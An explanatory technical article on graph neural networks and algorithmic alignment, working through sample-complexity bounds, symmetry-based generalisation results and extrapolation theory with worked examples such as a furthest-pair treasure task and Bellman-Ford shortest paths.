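# Why graph neural networks suit relational reasoning, and how far theory explains it

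## Relational tasks and the networks compared on them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that works on a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) with edges joining some of them. It holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each node and updates that vector using the vectors of connected nodes. Researchers use GNNs to model things such as molecules, road traffic and recommendations. On tasks about relations between objects, GNNs often learn from fewer examples than more general networks. The leading explanation, algorithmic alignment, is that a network learns a task more easily when its computation has the same structure as an algorithm that solves it.

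*What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) includes a small puzzle that makes a good running example. Each instance contains 25 treasures, and each treasure has a position (eight whole numbers from 0 to 20), a value from 0 to 100 and one of six colours. The task is to name the colours of the two treasures that are furthest apart, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences along the eight coordinates. The order of the two colours does not matter, so there are 21 possible answers.

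Finding the furthest pair of treasures is a relational task because the answer depends on relations between objects and not only on each object's own features. Whether a treasure belongs to the pair may change when another treasure moves. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction for questions about pictures in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*. Asking for the size of the brown sphere requires one object's attributes, while asking whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow cylinder requires a comparison.

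### Five designs

The simplest option is a feed-forward network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which passes one input of fixed length through successive layers. For the treasures, that input is the 25 descriptions joined end to end, or 250 numbers. Each of the 250 positions has its own weights, so training the weights for treasure 3 has no direct effect on those for treasure 17. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) notes that such a layer lets every input interact with every other and reuses no weights.

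A recurrent network (RNN) takes the treasures one at a time and updates a memory with the same weights at every step: $m_t = f(m_{t-1}, X_t)$. When the last treasure arrives, the network can compare it with the other 24 only through what the memory has kept of them. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) shows that for tasks such as finding nearest neighbours among N items, the size of any recurrent model must grow at least in proportion to N, while a transformer whose size grows like $(\log N)^3$ is enough.

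Zaheer and colleagues proposed a design for unordered inputs in *Deep Sets* (2017). It applies one small network to each object separately, adds up the results and applies a second network to the total:

$$y = \rho\Big(\sum_{s \in S} \phi(X_s)\Big)$$

Here S is the set of objects, $X_s$ is the description of object s, and $\phi$ and $\rho$ are MLPs applied to each object and to the sum, respectively. The network processes each object separately before the sum, which matters for relational tasks. Xu and colleagues prove that a sum of single-object terms cannot equal a distance. Suppose g(x, y) is zero exactly when x = y, and g(x, y) = f(x) + f(y). Setting y = x gives 2f(x) = 0 for every x, so f is zero everywhere. Then g is also zero everywhere, which contradicts the assumption.

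Deep Sets can still compute distances, because the second network works on the total. Suppose there are two objects, with one coordinate each, x and y, and the first network outputs each coordinate and its square. The totals are A = x + y and B = x² + y², and (x − y)² = 2B − A². With 25 treasures, though, the second network has to recover the positions from the totals and then compare them all. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, observe that nothing in the design helps with this, so the network has to learn all of its relational reasoning.

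GNNs bring pairs in from the start, through message passing. For every edge, a small network computes a message from the vectors at its two ends. Each node then combines its incoming messages by an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, mean or maximum; this step is called aggregation. Finally the node updates its own vector. Molecules come with ready-made edges in the form of chemical bonds. The treasures do not, so Xu and colleagues connect every treasure to every other, which makes a complete graph, and use

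$$h_s^{(k)} = \sum_{t \in S} \text{MLP}_1^{(k)}\big(h_s^{(k-1)}, h_t^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad y = \text{MLP}_2\Big(\sum_{s \in S} h_s^{(K)}\Big)$$

where $h_s^{(0)} = X_s$ and K is the number of rounds.

A hand-built solution shows that one round is enough to find the furthest pair. The message network computes the distance d between two treasures and writes $e^{ad}$ into one of 21 slots, the slot for their two colours, with zeros in the rest. After the messages are summed, the slot with the largest total gives the answer. Distances here are whole numbers and $e^6$ is about 403, so with a = 6 the furthest pair outweighs the other 299 pairs combined, unless there is a tie. For each pair, the message network only has to compute one distance and look up one pair of colours.

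The transformer, the design behind current language models, also works on pairs. Its central operation is attention:

$$h_i' = \sum_{j} w_{ij} W_V h_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_j)}{\sum_{l} \exp(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_l)}$$

Training sets the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, but the network computes the weights $w_{ij}$ anew for each input. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, interprets this as message passing on a complete graph. The message from j to i is $w_{ij} W_V h_j$, the incoming messages are summed, and an MLP updates each object separately. In practice, a layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel so that it can handle several kinds of relation.

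The transformer is similar to the GNN above but not identical. A GNN's message network can compute any function of the sender and receiver together, whereas in attention the content of the message depends only on the sender, and the receiver affects only the message's weight, a single number per head. Language models also add positional encodings, features that mark each word's place in the sentence. These are left out for treasures, so the transformer treats its input as a set.

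| Design | What it reuses | Does reordering the objects change the answer? | Where two objects first meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Nothing | It can | First layer, with separate weights for each position |
| RNN | One update, at every step | It can | In the memory |
| Deep Sets | One function, on every object | No | After the sum |
| GNN on a complete graph | One function, on every pair | No | In the message |
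| Transformer without positional encodings | One attention rule, on every pair | No, once a sum or mean pools the outputs | In the attention weight |

### Counting orderings and pairs

A network is permutation invariant if its output stays the same when its input objects are reordered. The sums in Deep Sets and in the GNN guarantee this for any weights, but an MLP has no such guarantee. There are n! ways to order n objects, and Battaglia and colleagues point out that in the worst case an MLP could treat each ordering as a fundamentally different input. A scene with 25 treasures has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orderings, while the experiment of Xu and colleagues used 60,000 training examples. In practice, a trained MLP may carry over part of what it learns from one ordering to another. An RNN could also treat each ordering as a different input. It shares its weights across steps, which suits a sentence,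 where order carries meaning, but a set of treasures has no natural order.

Invariance cannot be the GNN's whole advantage, because Deep Sets has it too. The GNN also applies a single function to all pairs. Santoro and colleagues note that an MLP must instead learn n² identical copies of that function and store them in different parts of its weights. With 25 treasures, that is 625 copies, counting both directions and each treasure paired with itself.

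The same sharing multiplies the training examples. In an example from Battaglia and colleagues, a scene of four balls, all connected by springs, supplies twelve examples of how one ball acts on another. By that count, a single set of treasures supplies 600. The practical gain may be far less than 600-fold, because the training label covers the whole set and gives no distance for any single pair, and pairs that share a treasure are not independent.

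### Equal power, unequal learning

Expressivity, the range of functions a network can represent with some choice of weights, mostly fails to explain why MLPs and Deep Sets do worse on such tasks. Given enough width, Deep Sets can approximate any continuous permutation-invariant function on sets of bounded size. A GNN can imitate any Deep Sets model, since its pair function can ignore one of its two arguments. Xu and colleagues show that an MLP can imitate any GNN by copying the pair function once for every pair of input positions, adding up the results with fixed weights, and stacking further layers for further rounds. To handle sets of different sizes, one builds an MLP for each size and adds a layer that selects among them.

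All three designs can represent the same functions of a set, but their test accuracies differ widely. Xu and colleagues conclude that the differences "must come from generalization", meaning what the networks learn from a limited number of examples. They also tuned every model until it fitted its training data perfectly, which rules out failure to train as the explanation.

This conclusion assumes enough width, and several results show that the required width can be large. Wagstaff and colleagues prove that Deep Sets is universal for sets of up to M numbers if and only if the vectors it sums have at least M entries. With M − 1 entries, its worst-case error on some functions is no better than that of a constant guess. *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks* (Zweig and Bruna, 2022) constructs a function that a network working on pairs of objects can approximate at modest size,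 while Deep Sets needs a sum whose width grows exponentially with the number and dimension of the objects.

Their proof covers only networks with complex-analytic activation functions, a restriction that *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) identifies as the weak point. For instance, taking the real part of a complex number is not complex-analytic, but an ordinary network can do the equivalent by reading one of two inputs. Without the restriction, according to the paper, polynomial width is enough. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) found a different kind of gap, between transformers and feed-forward or recurrent networks. On a task of averaging a few selected inputs, the size of feed-forward and recurrent networks must grow polynomially with the length of the input, while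 a transformer's grows only logarithmically.

"Must" is therefore a little strong. A network too small to represent the true function can still fit a finite training set perfectly and then fail on new data. Xu and colleagues tried layers of up to 5,000 units for Deep Sets and MLPs on this task. That is far more than the 25 entries that Wagstaff and colleagues require, but their threshold is for objects described by one number each, and each treasure is described by ten.

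*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) gives better support for the view that the difference lies in learning, because its bounds hold however large the weaker networks are. In its task, each of N positions carries pointers to q others, and the correct output at each position is a function of the q items it points to. A one-layer transformer with at least q heads can learn this from a number of examples that hardly depends on N, while recurrent networks need a number that grows as a power of N. If all positions carry the same pointers, recurrent networks also need a number that hardly depends on N, but feed-forward networks still need examples in proportion to N. The bounds assume particular idealised training rules, and the task is retrieval, which is much simpler than finding a furthest pair.

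The survey *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) treats representation, generalisation and extrapolation as separate problems. For the treasures, representation concerns whether suitable weights exist. Generalisation is accuracy on new data that resemble the training data, such as new sets of 25 treasures after training on sets of 25. Extrapolation would be accuracy on data unlike the training data, such as sets of 100 or positions far outside the original grid.

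Success at one does not guarantee success at the next. The MLP cannot accept 100 treasures because its input has a fixed length. The GNN can accept them without any change, but the hand-built weights above, which are exactly right for every set of 25, can be wrong for larger sets. A set of 100 has 4,950 pairs, and with a = 6 the furthest pair outweighs only about 400 pairs, combined, that are one unit shorter.

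### Where the idea came from

Gori, Monfardini and Scarselli described a neural network for graphs in 2005, and Scarselli and colleagues set out the graph neural network (GNN) model more fully in 2009. In 2016 Battaglia and colleagues introduced interaction networks, which predict the motion of physical objects from their pairwise effects on one another. Although trained to predict a single time step, these networks could simulate thousands, and they generalized to systems with half or twice as many objects. In 2017 Santoro and colleagues introduced relation networks, which apply one function to every pair of objects, sum the results and pass the total to a second network. A relation network amounts to a GNN with a single round of message passing. Their paper illustrates relational reasoning with a child who proposes a race between the two trees in a park that are furthest apart.

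In a 2018 paper that was part review and part position paper, Battaglia and colleagues grouped these models under the heading of relational inductive biases. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer some solutions to others that fit the training data equally well, and a relational one constrains how objects may interact in the computation. They rated the relational bias of fully connected layers as weak and described that of recurrent layers as a bias towards sequence, while a graph network uses the relations specified by its input graph. They also warned that a bias that does not match the problem can hurt performance.

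They conceded that their term was "not a precise, formal definition", and it can't be used to estimate how many fewer examples a given design will need on a given task, or to explain why a GNN should do well on one relational task and badly on another. Xu and colleagues then replaced this general notion of bias with a measurable one, the fit between a network's modules and the steps of an algorithm.

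## Proofs that matching structure reduces the examples needed

Xu and colleagues start from a standard measure of how hard a function is to learn, PAC learning (short for "probably approximately correct"). A training method receives M random examples of a function g and returns its own version, f. It has learned g if f is close to g on nearly all new inputs from the same distribution D:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big[\,\|f(x) - g(x)\| \le \epsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

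The sample complexity of g is the smallest number of examples, M, needed to learn g to within error ε with failure probability at most δ. A function counts as simple if its sample complexity is low.

The second ingredient is the module, a smaller network that forms part of a larger one. A GNN with one round of message passing has two: the MLP that computes messages, and the MLP that turns the final sum into an answer. Suppose that swapping each module for an exact function $f_i$ would make the network carry out a correct algorithm for g. Those functions are the steps that training has to find. The network aligns with the algorithm, with value M, if

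$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i, \epsilon, \delta) \le M$$

where n is the number of modules and C is the sample complexity of a step for the module that has to learn it. The value is therefore the number of modules times the cost of the hardest step, and a small value means good alignment. An MLP is a single module, so its one step is the whole of g.

### One update or a whole loop

Shortest paths are the standard illustration. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the least cost of travelling from a source s to every other node. It starts with the cost of going there directly, $d_1(u) = \text{cost}(s,u)$, and then repeats one update:

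$$d_k(u) = \min_v \big\{ d_{k-1}(v) + \text{cost}(v,u) \big\}$$

Staying at a node adds no distance. Suppose that the distance is 2 from s to a, 7 from s to b, and 3 from a to b. The first round gives b a distance of 7, and the second lowers it to 2 + 3 = 5. This is dynamic programming, which solves a problem by repeatedly combining the answers to smaller problems of the same kind. Here the smaller problems are finding the shortest routes with fewer steps.

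A GNN has the same layout. The vector at node u holds the current distance, the message from v to u is $d(v) + \text{cost}(v,u)$, and the aggregation takes the minimum. The design already includes the rounds and the loop over neighbours, so training only has to find the update. With sum aggregation, which Xu and colleagues used in their experiments, the modules also have to approximate the minimum, for instance with exponentials like those in the furthest-pair construction.

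An MLP also has to learn the loop. After seven rounds among 11 nodes, the answer as a single function of the edge lengths is a minimum over 11⁶ routes, or about 1.8 million.

### The price of a module

To put numbers on alignment, one needs a sample complexity for the modules. Xu and colleagues take theirs from Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, who studied an MLP with one hidden layer, so wide that training barely moves any single weight. In this setting, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, the network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The result covers functions that are sums of powers,

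$$g(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j (\beta_j \cdot x)^{p_j}$$

where each power is either 1 or even. For a function with one output, Xu and colleagues state the bound as

$$C(g, \epsilon, \delta) = O\left(\frac{\sum_j p_j\,|\alpha_j|\,\|\beta_j\|^{p_j} + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

Each extra term and each larger coefficient increases the number of examples needed. A loop over many objects has many terms, which is the formal reason to expect an MLP to have trouble learning one. If the aggregation takes the minimum, a Bellman-Ford message only requires adding two numbers, which contributes just √2.

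The theory's conditions are far from practice. Arora and colleagues assume inputs of length 1 and labels no larger than 1, and they train only the first layer. Their theorem on training speed requires a width that grows at least as fast as the seventh power of the number of examples. For the 60,000 examples of the treasure task, that power is about 3 × 10³³, while the GNN modules in the experiment had 128 or 256 units per layer. Strictly speaking, the bound does not cover the treasure task, because the task's distances are sums of absolute values, which sums of powers can only approximate, and its answer is a category.

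### From modules to a whole network

Xu and colleagues prove in their main theorem that if a network aligns with g at value M, then M examples are enough for the whole network to learn g, with error O(ε) and failure probability O(δ). The theorem assumes an unusual training method, in which the modules learn one after another and each receives correct labels for its own step. In a GNN for shortest paths, the first module would learn the one-step distances. The next module would take those learned distances as input and the true two-step distances as labels, and so on.

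The proof also makes two smoothness assumptions. A small change in the training inputs changes the learned function by at most $L_0$ times as much, and the learned function magnifies the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of $L_1$. If the inputs to a module are off by e, its output is off by at most $(L_0 + L_1)e + \epsilon$. With $L_0 + L_1 = 2$, seven modules in a row can turn an error of ε into one of 127ε. Since the number of examples grows as 1/ε², bringing the final error back down to ε would take about 16,000 times as many examples. This growth does not appear in the theorem, because O(ε) absorbs the smoothness constants and the number of objects.

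In practice, the training data contain only the final answers. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave to future work the analysis of end-to-end training, in which all the modules learn together from those answers.

### Ten objects

A corollary combines the two theorems for a simple relational function, the sum of squared differences over all pairs:

$$g = \sum_{i,j} (X_i - X_j)^2$$

In an example with ten objects, each a single number, the GNN's pair module has to learn $(x-y)^2$, which is one term with α = 1, β = (1, −1) and p = 2. Since ‖β‖² = 2, this term contributes 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 to the module's bound. The second module only has to pass on the total, so its bound is 1. The alignment value is the number of modules times the larger bound, which is 2 × 4 = 8 in units of 1/ε², leaving out the logarithm.

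The MLP has to learn every term at once. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, each contributing 4, so the leading term is 360. Every way of writing this g as a combination of squares gives a leading term of at least 360. The MLP's figure is 90 times that of the pair module and 45 times the GNN's alignment value, and both ratios grow as the square of the number of objects. Adding the logarithm, which is the same size for both networks, narrows the ratios somewhat.

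These figures are upper bounds on the number of examples each network needs, so the corollary does not prove that the MLP needs more than the GNN. The comparison is also uneven because, in this training scheme, the GNN receives the correct value for individual pairs, while the MLP receives only the total.

The pair module's errors can also add up in the sum. If the module is off by ε in the same direction on every pair, the total is off by 90ε. Xu and colleagues leave this error out because, they say, an MLP incurs it too. But the MLP's bound already covers its error on the total, since all 90 terms are inside the function it learns. To guarantee a total within ε, the pair module must be within ε/90 on each pair, which raises the GNN's bound to 4/(ε/90)², or 32,400/ε². By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the GNN's bound is 90 times the MLP's.

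The bound for a module seems to need a correction too. Arora and colleagues limit the error to about $\sqrt{2Q/n}$, where n is the number of examples and Q measures how complicated the labels are, and they show that √Q is at most three times the sum in the bound. So the number of examples should grow with the square of that sum, whereas Xu and colleagues leave it unsquared. Rescaling the outputs also supports squaring the sum. Doubling all the outputs and the tolerance ε leaves the problem unchanged, so the number of examples needed should stay the same. The leading term of the bound does stay the same if the sum is squared, but halves if it isn't.

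The table gives the leading terms for ten objects under both versions, in units of 1/ε² and leaving out the constants that both networks share. In the last row, the errors on different pairs have random signs and partly cancel, so the total is off by about √90 times the error on one pair.

| Errors on the 90 pairs | GNN, as published | MLP, as published | GNN, squared | MLP, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
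| Ignored | 4 | 360 | 16 | 129,600 |
| All add up | 32,400 | 360 | 129,600 | 129,600 |
| Partly cancel | 360 | 360 | 1,440 | 129,600 |

With the squared bound, the GNN and MLP tie exactly in the worst case. Two other adjustments favour the GNN. First, the theory requires inputs of length 1, but a vector of ten numbers of a typical size is √5 times as long as a vector of two. Rescaling for this would multiply the MLP's squared figure by 25. Second, a set of ten independently drawn objects supplies at least five independent pairs for the pair module to learn from, but the theorem's count includes only one. I expect the GNN to need fewer examples under most reasonable ways of calculating the bounds, but the factor of 90 depends heavily on which is used.

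### The choice of algorithm

Alignment relates a network to one particular algorithm, but several algorithms may compute the same function. For example, the sum of squared differences can be written as g = 20B − 2A², where A is the sum of the ten numbers and B is the sum of their squares. A Deep Sets model can compute this without processing any pairs. Its first module has to output x and x², and its second has to compute 20B − 2A², which has a complexity of 20 + 4 = 24. The alignment value is 48, much closer to the GNN's 8 than to the MLP's 360. Someone who considered only the pairwise algorithm would have predicted that Deep Sets does badly here.

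Xu and colleagues compare the search for the best alignment to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which no general method can compute. They point out that any alignment with an acceptable sample complexity will do. This is reasonable when the aim is to show that a network can learn a task, but a prediction that a network will fail is harder to support because it requires ruling out every algorithm the network might match.

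Researchers can also choose the matching algorithm after seeing the result. In Xu and colleagues' shortest-path experiments, GNNs with four rounds did about as well as GNNs with seven, although Bellman-Ford needs seven. They attribute this to an algorithm that searches from both ends at once and joins the two halves at the best midpoint. The explanation is plausible, but their definition of algorithmic alignment gives no way to identify that algorithm in advance.

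The analysis covers only MLPs, Deep Sets and GNNs, so it includes no theorem about recurrent networks. One could apply the definition to an RNN by treating its update as the module. For the furthest pair, that update would have to compare each new treasure with all the earlier ones, which itself requires a loop. But Xu and colleagues do not derive a bound for RNNs, so the theoretical case against them depends on the separate results about memory and retrieval.

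### Gains from symmetry alone

Other proofs assume only that the answer has some symmetry, such as permutation invariance, and don't need an algorithm. They show what a learner gains from having that symmetry built in.

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) starts from the effect of averaging a predictor's outputs over all orderings of the input. If the true function ignores order and all orderings are equally likely, averaging reduces the squared error by exactly the mean square of the part of the predictor that depended on order. The error therefore falls unless the predictor already ignored order.

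They then calculate the improvement for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. With d inputs, n > d + 1 examples and noise of variance σ², the expected gap for a function that ignores order is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d-1}{n-d-1}$$

For 25 objects with one number each, 100 examples give a gap of 24/74 of the noise variance, or about a third. With 1,000 examples, the gap falls to about 2.5%. Without noise, there is no gap at these sample sizes because ordinary regression recovers the true function exactly. With ten examples, a gap of about 22% of the variance of the answers remains even without noise.

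This gap is strict and exact, but it is shown only for a very limited class of functions. A linear function of 25 numbers that ignores their order can only be a multiple of their sum, so the result covers no relational task.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, treat a much richer class. They study kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth function to noisy data, and find that the error shrinks as

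$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2 V}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}$$

where d is the dimension of the inputs, s is the smoothness of the function and V is the volume of the input space after merging inputs that differ only by the symmetry. For sets of m objects, merging the orderings divides the volume by m!, so n examples are worth n × m! examples without the symmetry. For ten objects that is a factor of 3.6 million. The same factor holds for graphs with m nodes.

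They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The gap is between the hardest symmetric function and the hardest function of any kind, so it does not imply that a kernel without the symmetry does m! times worse on a particular symmetric target.

*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) also shows that the effective gain grows with the number of examples and approaches the number of symmetries only in the limit. The theory requires the order of smoothness, s, to exceed d/2. The positions of 25 treasures have 200 coordinates, so s would have to exceed 100, but a distance built from absolute values has kinks. The factor of m! is also the same for Deep Sets as for GNNs.

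Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove a strict gap in the number of examples the two kinds of network need, taking the training method into account. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, and a fully connected network is an MLP. A wide enough MLP can copy any convolutional network, so expressivity cannot explain the gap, and the same is true for GNNs.

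A toy task illustrates their argument. Each input is zero except at one of d positions, where it is +1 or −1, and the label is that sign. If an MLP starts from Gaussian random weights and learns by stochastic gradient descent, rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way does not change the distribution of its predictions. This distribution therefore depends on the test input only through its inner products with the training inputs. If the test input's nonzero position did not occur in training, these inner products are all zero whichever sign it has, so the network can only guess. After d/2 examples, at least half the positions have not occurred, so the error is at least 25%.

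In the main task, the inputs are Gaussian and the label indicates whether the first half of the coordinates has a larger sum of squares than the second half. The number of examples the MLP needs grows as d², where d is the number of coordinates, while the number a convolutional network needs does not depend on d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and d² is about 9.4 million.

The proof depends on training that treats all rotations alike. Stochastic gradient descent does this, with or without momentum, but the Adam optimiser, which Xu and colleagues used to train all their models, does not. For Adam, Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap on a different task, where the MLP needs a number of examples proportional to d and the convolutional network needs a constant number. Their guarantee for the convolutional network applies to the weights that best fit the data, which Adam might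 not find.

The rotation argument also applies to an MLP that reads a list of treasures. To turn it into a theorem about GNNs, one would have to prove that, on some relational task, the MLP needs many examples and the GNN needs few.

### Dynamic programming beyond Bellman-Ford

The claim that GNNs suit dynamic programming in general goes well beyond the shortest-path example. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) object that the original paper mentioned the connection only in passing and demonstrated it for only one algorithm. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them, to describe both GNNs and dynamic programming with a single diagram.

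The diagram has three stages. The first copies the data for each message to the place where the message is computed, the second combines those data into a message, and the third aggregates the messages at their destination. For Bellman-Ford, the first stage brings together the distance of node v and the weight of the edge from v to u. The second adds them, and the third takes the minimum. A GNN uses the same stages, with ordinary arithmetic on real numbers and an MLP to process the messages.

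In this account, the nodes of the graph are the subproblems of the dynamic program. For Bellman-Ford, these are the nodes of the original graph, but in other cases they are not the objects in the input. One example is subset sum, the problem of deciding whether any subset of some given numbers adds up to zero. A textbook dynamic program solves it by recording the totals that the first i numbers can reach. The GNN's graph does not match this program, because the subproblems are totals and the graph has one node per number. Xu and colleagues instead argue that GNNs cannot learn subset sum efficiently because it is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general algorithm is known, and so dynamic programming cannot solve it. But the textbook program becomes slow only when the numbers are large, and six numbers between −200 and 200, as in their data, have at most 2,401 possible totals.

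The diagram also suggests changes to the network. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm finds the distances between all pairs of nodes by checking, for each pair, whether a detour through a third node is shorter. Each check involves three nodes, while an ordinary GNN message involves two. Dudzik and Veličković therefore added messages for triples of nodes. They tested the design on 27 tasks from CLRS, a benchmark of classical algorithms, using test inputs unlike the training data. Average accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.1% on tasks centred on edges, and from 35.4% to 36.3% on the others.

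The larger gain was modest but appeared where they had predicted. In a smaller experiment on six algorithms, accuracy on Floyd-Warshall rose only from 7.5% to 9.0%. Triples also require more computation, because a graph with 64 nodes has 4,096 ordered pairs but 262,144 ordered triples. The paper makes the notion of alignment more precise, but it contains no new bound on the number of examples and so doesn't strengthen the link from alignment to learning.

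### Training without intermediate labels

That link is still incomplete for end-to-end training. As Xu and colleagues note, Du and colleagues proved in 2019 that infinitely wide GNNs can learn certain smooth functions by gradient descent, but algorithms form a broader class.

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a GNN can learn to execute graph algorithms exactly, again in the limit of infinite width. The MLP at each node trains directly on binary instructions that spell out the local update, rather than on graphs paired with their answers. The number of instructions stays constant or grows only logarithmically with the size of the largest graph allowed. This is a strong form of the idea that a GNN needs to learn only one update, but someone must already know that update to write the instructions.

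Other proofs assume that training succeeds. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives guarantees for a broad class of algorithms, provided that the network reaches a low enough training loss, including a penalty on its weights, on a suitable training set. It leaves proving that gradient descent reaches such a loss to future work. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for the Bellman-Ford algorithm and shows only by experiment that gradient descent finds the right solution.

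*Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that labels for the intermediate steps roughly halved the number of examples a GNN needed to learn Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, and Prim's, which finds the cheapest set of edges connecting all nodes. If that is typical, the labels that the theorem assumes do help, but their effect is fairly small next to the gaps that the theory predicts. Prim's algorithm needed more examples than Dijkstra's or breadth-first search, the third algorithm in the study. One suggested reason is that the steps of Prim's algorithm are not local, which would fit the idea of alignment.

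A different approach is distillation, in which a large model learns the task first and a smaller model is then trained to reproduce what it learned. Le and Weber (2026) study this in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, where the smaller model is a GNN. Each node holds a single bit, and the update is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. One example task is to determine whether a path of at most two steps joins two given nodes. A simple update is enough for this task because the loop that repeats it is built into the GNN, whereas Le and Weber prove that no ordinary decision tree of polynomial size can represent the whole computation.

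Their guarantee depends on what the large model represents internally. For every partial path starting at the root of the decision tree, the result of running the whole algorithm with that path alone as the update must be expressible as a weighted sum of the large model's internal activations. If this condition holds, their method recovers an accurate GNN from a number of samples that grows only polynomially.

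The running time, however, grows exponentially with the number of nodes. It is polynomial in $2^{nrl}$, among other quantities, where n is the number of nodes, r the depth of the tree and l the number of rounds. For ten nodes, a tree of depth 3 and two rounds, $2^{nrl}$ is about 10¹⁸. Le and Weber therefore call the method efficient only for graphs of a fixed size, with few rounds and shallow trees. The result also assumes a large model that has already learned the task, so it does not establish how many examples a GNN would need to learn the same algorithm from scratch.

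## Proofs about inputs larger than or unlike the training data

A bound on sample complexity gives no guarantee for graphs larger than those in the training data. The definition of PAC learning covers only inputs from D, the distribution that produced the training examples. If every training example is a set of 25 treasures, a set of 100 has probability zero under D. A network that gives the correct answer for every set of 25 but outputs random colours for every set of 100 still satisfies the definition.

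Some GNNs do work on larger inputs, though, such as the interaction networks that Battaglia and colleagues ran on systems with twice as many objects as in training. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to work out when this should happen. They define extrapolation error as the expected loss over only those inputs outside the range of the training data, so good results on familiar inputs cannot hide failures elsewhere. They begin with MLPs because these are the parts of a GNN that training adjusts.

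### Straight lines outside the training range

The MLPs in this work mostly use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z) for an input z. If the network's input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, so that it equals tv for growing t, a hidden unit with weights w and bias b computes max(0, t(w·v) + b). The unit switches on or off at most once, at t = −b/(w·v), and after that its output is either zero or linear in t. A network with one hidden layer and finitely many units is therefore exactly linear in t after the last switch.

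The first theorem of Xu, Zhang and colleagues extends this to the NTK regime, where the network is infinitely wide and units can switch at any distance. For a ReLU network f with one hidden layer, any direction v and any step h > 0,

$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The slope $\beta_v$ can differ between directions, and the remaining curvature fades in proportion to 1/t. Trained networks of ordinary size behaved the same way. Along random directions outside the training range, a straight line fitted their output with an R² above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases.

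An MLP can therefore learn y = x² accurately between −1 and 1 and be far off at x = 10. If it extrapolates along the tangent at x = 1, it predicts 19 instead of 100.

A network can extrapolate incorrectly even when the target is linear. Take a network with one input and no biases, and train it only on positive inputs with the labels y = 3x. A hidden unit with a negative input weight outputs zero on every training example, so its weights receive no gradient. Only such units are active on negative inputs, so the network's output there remains what it was at random initialization. The second theorem therefore requires the training data to cover every direction. Under that condition, the learned function converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows. In the NTK regime, 2d examples are enough to recover a linear function of d inputs exactly, provided that one lies along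 each of d perpendicular directions and one lies opposite each of those.

### Building the minimum into the network

A GNN can still compute a non-linear function on new inputs if the non-linear step is part of its fixed design. In the small shortest-path example, two routes reach node b, with lengths 7 and 5. Each message is a distance plus an edge length, which is a linear function, and min aggregation selects the 5. If every length becomes ten times larger, a message network that has learned to add produces 70 and 50, and the minimum, 50, is again correct.

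Sum aggregation needs curved functions to approximate the minimum. Suppose the message depends only on the length x of a route. The message network could output $e^{-2x}$ and the next MLP could compute −½ ln of the total, which for routes of 7 and 5 gives 4.99, close to the minimum of 5. MLPs can approximate both curves within the training range. Far outside it, each entry of the message becomes roughly αx + β, and two such entries add up to α(x₁ + x₂) + 2β. The total is then the same for routes of 70 and 50 as for two routes of 60, so no later MLP can recover the minimum, which is 50 in the first case and 60 in the second.

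Xu, Zhang and colleagues generalise from this example to a condition they call linear algorithmic alignment. A network meets it if replacing its MLPs with suitable linear functions would make it carry out the algorithm. The original notion of alignment only requires each step to be easy to learn on familiar data, and allows the step to be nonlinear. They hypothesise that linear alignment leads to good extrapolation, and prove it for one task.

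The task is to find the highest degree in a graph, where a node's degree is the number of its neighbours. The network does one round of message passing with sum aggregation, then takes the maximum over all nodes. Each training graph is described by a vector of four numbers: the highest degree, the lowest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. If these vectors span all four dimensions, the network, trained in the NTK regime, learns to compute the highest degree of every graph, whatever its size.

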